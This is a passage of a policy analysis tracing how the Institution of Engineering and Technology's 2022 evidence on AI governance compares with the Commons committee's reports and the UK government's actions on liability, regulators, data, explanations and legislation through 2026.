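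"Smallest" has no fixed meaning when the changes are in different units. Compared with the applicant's present circumstances, the extra income is a rise of 21% and the extra time at the address a rise of 75%, so the income change is smaller. But if incomes among all applicants vary by £50,000 and time at an address by 30 years, the income change is 12% of the range and the address change only 5%, so the address change is smaller. The council has to choose a measure, and that choice determines which change it tells the applicant about. Neither measure reflects which change the applicant could actually make.

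The explanation also doesn't show whether the rule is fair. Giving points for staying at one address disadvantages people who have to move often, such as those on short tenancies. The council could accurately tell them to wait 18 months without showing whether it should score people on time at an address at all.

The IET did not answer the committee's third question. Burges Salmon's *MPs to examine regulating AI in new inquiry* records that the question was how people should review and scrutinise decisions involving AI in the public and private sectors, and whether the current options for challenging the use of AI were adequate. BCS, the British Computer Society, answered the question, saying that proper review depends on an organisation's governance structures.

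### Very little on skills

The IET says almost nothing about skills in its submission. Its only request on the subject is in the answer about lessons from other countries, where it calls training essential for the officials, legislators and policymakers who will govern AI. It does not say what they should learn, who should teach them or what the training would cost. It also does not mention training engineers, although the 2016 joint response warned of a shortage of experts with PhDs.

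The IET's model was the United Arab Emirates, which it said had set up the world's first ministerial office for AI in 2017. It cited a projection in the UAE's own national strategy that AI would account for 13.6% of the country's GDP by 2030, and concluded that the UK needed more legislation and better guidance. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the figure is a forecast and nothing in the submission connects it to the training of officials or to any law. The IET also praised the United States government for consulting the public widely on a framework for trustworthy AI, an example more relevant to its argument.

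The IET made its requests on skills a year later, in its response to the white paper. It reported that half of the engineering employers who saw AI as important to growth lacked the skills to take advantage of it. It asked the government to fund short courses so that employees could keep retraining as the technology changed, and to expand support for longer specialist study, for example by paying the tuition fees for master's degrees in AI.

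## What the committee and the government did with the 2022 submission

The committee cited the IET's submission once each in its interim and final reports, both times for the same point about data. It didn't quote the IET or name it in the main text, and nobody from the IET gave oral evidence. Several of the committee's recommendations resemble the IET's requests, but other witnesses or the government had usually raised the same ideas.

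### Two footnotes

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), first cites the IET in paragraph 45. The committee wrote that researchers and developers rely on data to "test, train, operate and refine" AI, and footnote 63 cites the IET and Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation. The committee's wording is close to the IET's, which referred to using data "to train, test, and operate AI systems".

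The IET made this remark while asking for clearer law and guidance on the use of data. The committee used it only as an uncontroversial premise to open a discussion of bias, a word that does not appear in the IET's submission. In the next sentence it cited Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, who said that datasets contain bias because people compile them.

The second citation is in paragraph 137 of the final report, which UK Parliament published in May 2024. The committee repeated the statement about data and cited the same two sources in footnote 218. Its staff probably copied the citation without checking the submission again. The next footnote cites question 64 of the oral evidence for the point about bias, but the witness was discussing whether doctors would trust AI there. Footnote 64 of the interim report had cited question 13 for that point, so somebody seems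 to have mistaken the footnote number for the question number.

Apart from these footnotes, the IET appears only in the lists of published evidence. The committee cited only about a quarter of the contributors in the interim report and ten of 112 in the final one. Both reports list the Royal Academy of Engineering and the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme without citing them.

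The 33 witnesses included people from Google, Microsoft, the Metropolitan Police and the actors' union Equity, but nobody from a safety engineering body. Neither report mentions HSE or functional safety.

### The white paper and the IET's reply

The government published its own plan in a white paper in March 2023, while the committee was taking evidence. Its five principles were that AI should be safe and reliable, that organisations should be suitably open about how it works, that it should treat people fairly, that somebody should be accountable for it, and that people should be able to challenge its decisions and have harm put right. As DCMS had proposed in 2022, existing regulators would apply the principles in their own sectors, initially without a legal duty to do so. A central team in government would monitor risks and help regulators, and ministers would decide later whether an independent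 body should take over that work.

Ministers expected eventually to legislate for a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. Regulators would have to consider the principles but could still make their own decisions. HSE, for example, would have to think about explainability when writing guidance on the factory robot's camera, but it could still conclude that reliable detection mattered more. The duty would not establish who was liable if a worker was injured.

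In its response to the white paper, the IET called a statutory duty necessary and said it could foresee no equivalent alternative. It wanted the duty to be proportionate to risk, with exemptions. It also repeated, almost word for word, its suggestion that the government could set up an oversight body within HSE, and again asked for funded guidance from BSI or HSE.

The IET also supported the central team, and suggested that the Alan Turing Institute, the Information Commissioner's Office or Innovate UK could do some of the team's work. It didn't explain how they would share coordination with a new body inside HSE. It dropped its requests to train officials and to tell refused applicants what to change.

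The IET made a new point about computing power. The government had asked whether the amount of computing used to train a model would be a good basis for regulation. The IET thought not, because models were becoming more efficient. A model just below a fixed limit could soon match the abilities of an older model above it, so any threshold would have to keep moving.

### The call for an AI bill

The committee accepted in 2023 that relying on existing regulators was a sensible start, since new ones take time to set up. But it called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the parliamentary session beginning that November. It expected that if the government missed that session, there would be no new law until late 2025, and by then the EU's AI Act might have become the standard everyone followed.

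The committee and the IET's submission both called for legislation, but they asked for different things. The only content the committee specified for the bill was the "due regard" duty, which the government had already proposed. The committee left room for "further requirements that may emerge" without saying what they might be. The submission asked for law on liability, sanctions and data. The IET had supported the "due regard" duty in its response to the white paper, not in the submission.

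Other witnesses also wanted legislation, but for different purposes. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a law giving researchers access to large technology companies' data. But Google and Microsoft preferred principles. Hugh Milward of Microsoft called the EU's approach "a model of how not to do it".

The government replied in November 2023. It agreed with the twelve challenges the committee had identified, according to the law firm Wiggin. Bristows' *AI Governance Update* records that it also said it was setting up a central function to deal with AI risks. But it would not rush to legislate before it had learned more about what the models could do. Computer Weekly reported in *UK government does not see need for specific AI legislation* that officials told MPs effective governance depended more on regulators' capacity and capability than on new statutory powers. In December the science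 secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the committee that "every Government will have to legislate eventually", but ruled out a bill before the election.

The committee had more success with its request for a review of gaps in regulators' powers and resources. In February 2024, the government promised to review their powers and remits. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, welcomed this in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*. Ministers had already said in the white paper that they would assess whether key regulators could apply the principles, so the committee was asking them to go further with work they had planned.

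The committee was more cautious about a bill in its final report. It said the next government should "stand ready" to legislate if existing law, regulators and voluntary commitments by AI companies proved insufficient, and should review the position every quarter. The IET had said in 2022 that existing law was already insufficient. The committee also asked which criteria would trigger legislation and gave computing power as a possible example, despite the weakness the IET had pointed out to the government.

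### Requests and outcomes

The table compares the IET's 2022 requests with the committee's two reports and with government action up to the 2024 election. Some of the government's actions were not responses to the committee, and none is known to have been a response to the IET.

| The IET's request | The committee in 2023 | The committee in 2024 | The government's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsibility for harm:** a law to clarify it | Policy must settle whether developers or providers are liable | Guidance on existing law, and statute "where appropriate" | Began a review of liability |
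| **Sanctions:** legal powers to punish misuse | Check whether regulators need new powers | Existing regulators should penalise abuses involving privacy, deepfakes and competition | Promised to review regulators' powers |
| **Data rights:** clarity on what developers may use | Establish and enforce the rights of those whose work trains AI | A licensing framework, payment for past infringements and a National Data Bank | Convened talks on a copyright code, which failed |
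| **Central oversight body:** coordination and sanctions, possibly within HSE | Stronger central coordination may be necessary | A steering committee with power to direct regulators where necessary | A central risk function and a steering committee |
| **Funded safety guidance:** from BSI or HSE | No recommendation | More money for regulators, but none specifically for safety guidance | £10 million for regulators; separately, a defence laboratory funded the IET's own guidance |
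| **Explanations:** disclose the use of AI and tell refused applicants what to change | Address the "black box" problem | Disclosure by more public bodies, human review and a right to challenge decisions | Required departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools |
| **Training of officials** | No recommendation | Assess civil servants' AI capability | Part of the £10 million, for regulators' expertise |

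### Liability

Liability is one of the closest matches between the institution's submission and the committee's report. The committee made it the ninth of its twelve challenges but cited four other submissions. Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh of Cambridge described supply chains that include cloud services, data centres and outside data sources. The Trades Union Congress said that so many organisations influence an AI system that it is hard to identify who is responsible for discrimination. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted obligations on developers, providers and users. DeepMind wanted responsibility to depend partly on which part of the chain was most likely to cause harm, and on what each company could do about it.

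The committee's headline question was whether developers or providers should be liable when third parties use AI "to do harm". The IET was worried about accidents in which nobody had used AI to do harm and the operator had done nothing wrong, such as when the robot's camera fails to recognise a worker. The committee's fuller discussion also covered unsafe uses, which is closer to the IET's concern.

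By 2024 the two were even closer. The committee wanted the government and regulators to publish guidance on who is liable under existing law and, where appropriate, to establish liability by statute instead of leaving it to the courts. It also described a new EU directive on defective products, but did not recommend that Britain copy it. The directive lets people claim against the manufacturer of a product and sometimes the manufacturer of a component, so under a similar rule the injured worker might have a claim against both the robot's manufacturer and the company that supplied the camera.

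The government had also heard about liability through its white paper consultation, in which many respondents wanted it to intervene. The IET was among those who had asked for clarity, so its argument reached ministers both directly and through the committee.

Early findings from the government's review of liability supported part of that argument. Ministers reported gaps in the law that made it hard to hold AI developers to account, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI adoption linked to risk understanding and regulation*. Businesses might be taking on risks they did not fully understand, which was discouraging them from adopting AI. These findings are better evidence than anything in the IET's submission for its claim that uncertainty holds companies back, though they concern businesses that use AI more than those that develop it.

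### Coordination without a new regulator

Katherine Holden of techUK proposed an expanded version of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which the competition, data protection, communications and financial regulators work together. The information company RELX wanted every regulator issuing rules on AI to take part. The committee's 2023 remark that a stronger central function might be necessary is at least as close to this evidence as to the IET's.

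The government then announced a steering committee of officials and key regulators. MPs wanted it to be able to direct regulators with overlapping responsibilities, while respecting their independence. It would have done much of the coordinating the IET wanted, but MPs left sanctions to the existing regulators.

The committee also called the £10 million for regulators "clearly insufficient". Divided equally among the 14 regulators that the government had asked to publish their plans for AI, it comes to about £714,000 each. That is about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover, which the committee used as a comparison, but this doesn't show how much money a regulator needs. If a specialist costs £100,000 a year, each regulator could hire seven for one year.

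### Data and explanations

On data, the committee concentrated on copyright. In February 2023 the government had withdrawn a proposal to let developers copy works protected by copyright for any kind of text and data mining. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin of UK Music told MPs that anyone using another person's work needs permission. The Library and Archives Copyright Alliance complained that withdrawing the proposal would stop the country benefiting fully from AI. The committee favoured licences and payment.

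The abandoned proposal would have let the manufacturer improve the robot's camera by training on the 50,000 workplace photographs without the copyright owners' permission, though data protection law might still have applied. Under a licensing framework, the manufacturer would have to pay. Either rule would be clear, and the IET had asked only for clarity, so the committee's recommendation matches the IET's request, as the opposite recommendation would have.

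The committee changed its emphasis on explanations between its 2023 and 2024 reports. In 2023 it quoted Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, who called it "a counsel of despair" to assume that future AI would inevitably be a black box. It also cited a Birmingham medical group that argued explainability should not be an absolute requirement for treatments proven safe and effective. In 2024 the committee accepted that some models would remain unexplainable and told regulators to prioritise testing their outputs.

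The committee didn't take up the IET's suggestion for refused applicants, though it would have fitted this approach because it relies only on testing outputs. The committee asked instead for trained people to review decisions on matters such as insurance and recruitment, and for a right to challenge those decisions. It came closer to the IET on disclosure, asking the government to extend its standard for reporting the use of algorithmic tools from departments to the public bodies they sponsor.

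### From the 2024 election to December 2026

UK Parliament dates the new Labour government's reply to the final report to 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report was published. The government agreed that the country needed AI legislation and promised to consult soon on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

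That was a clear change from the previous government's position, but it would not have met most of the IET's requests. A neural network that recognises people beside a robot arm is tiny compared with the most powerful models, so a law covering only those models would not change the legal position of its manufacturer, the factory or the injured worker. The government planned to leave most other AI to existing regulators and to help them develop guidance for their own sectors.

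Britain still had no dedicated AI act in December 2026. In a statement from his office on 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that a parliamentary committee had called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first.

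Safety guidance has developed separately from the legislation. BSI set up an AI Standards Hub with the Alan Turing Institute and the National Physical Laboratory, with government support, to help organisations understand and use AI standards. BSI had told the committee that standards offered a "business and consumer friendly alternative to regulation", whereas the IET wanted both standards and regulation. No approved code is expected from HSE, so the guidance that most directly meets the IET's request for funded guidance is still the IET's own, which Dstl helped to pay for.

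The IET has continued to ask for standards. When Keir Starmer's government announced its AI plan, Graham Herries, chair of the IET's Digital Futures Policy Centre, warned that AI was "not infallible". He called for robust software engineering, governance and operational standards wherever organisations use AI, according to Knowledgespeak's *IET welcomes Keir Starmer's AI plan with calls for diligence*.
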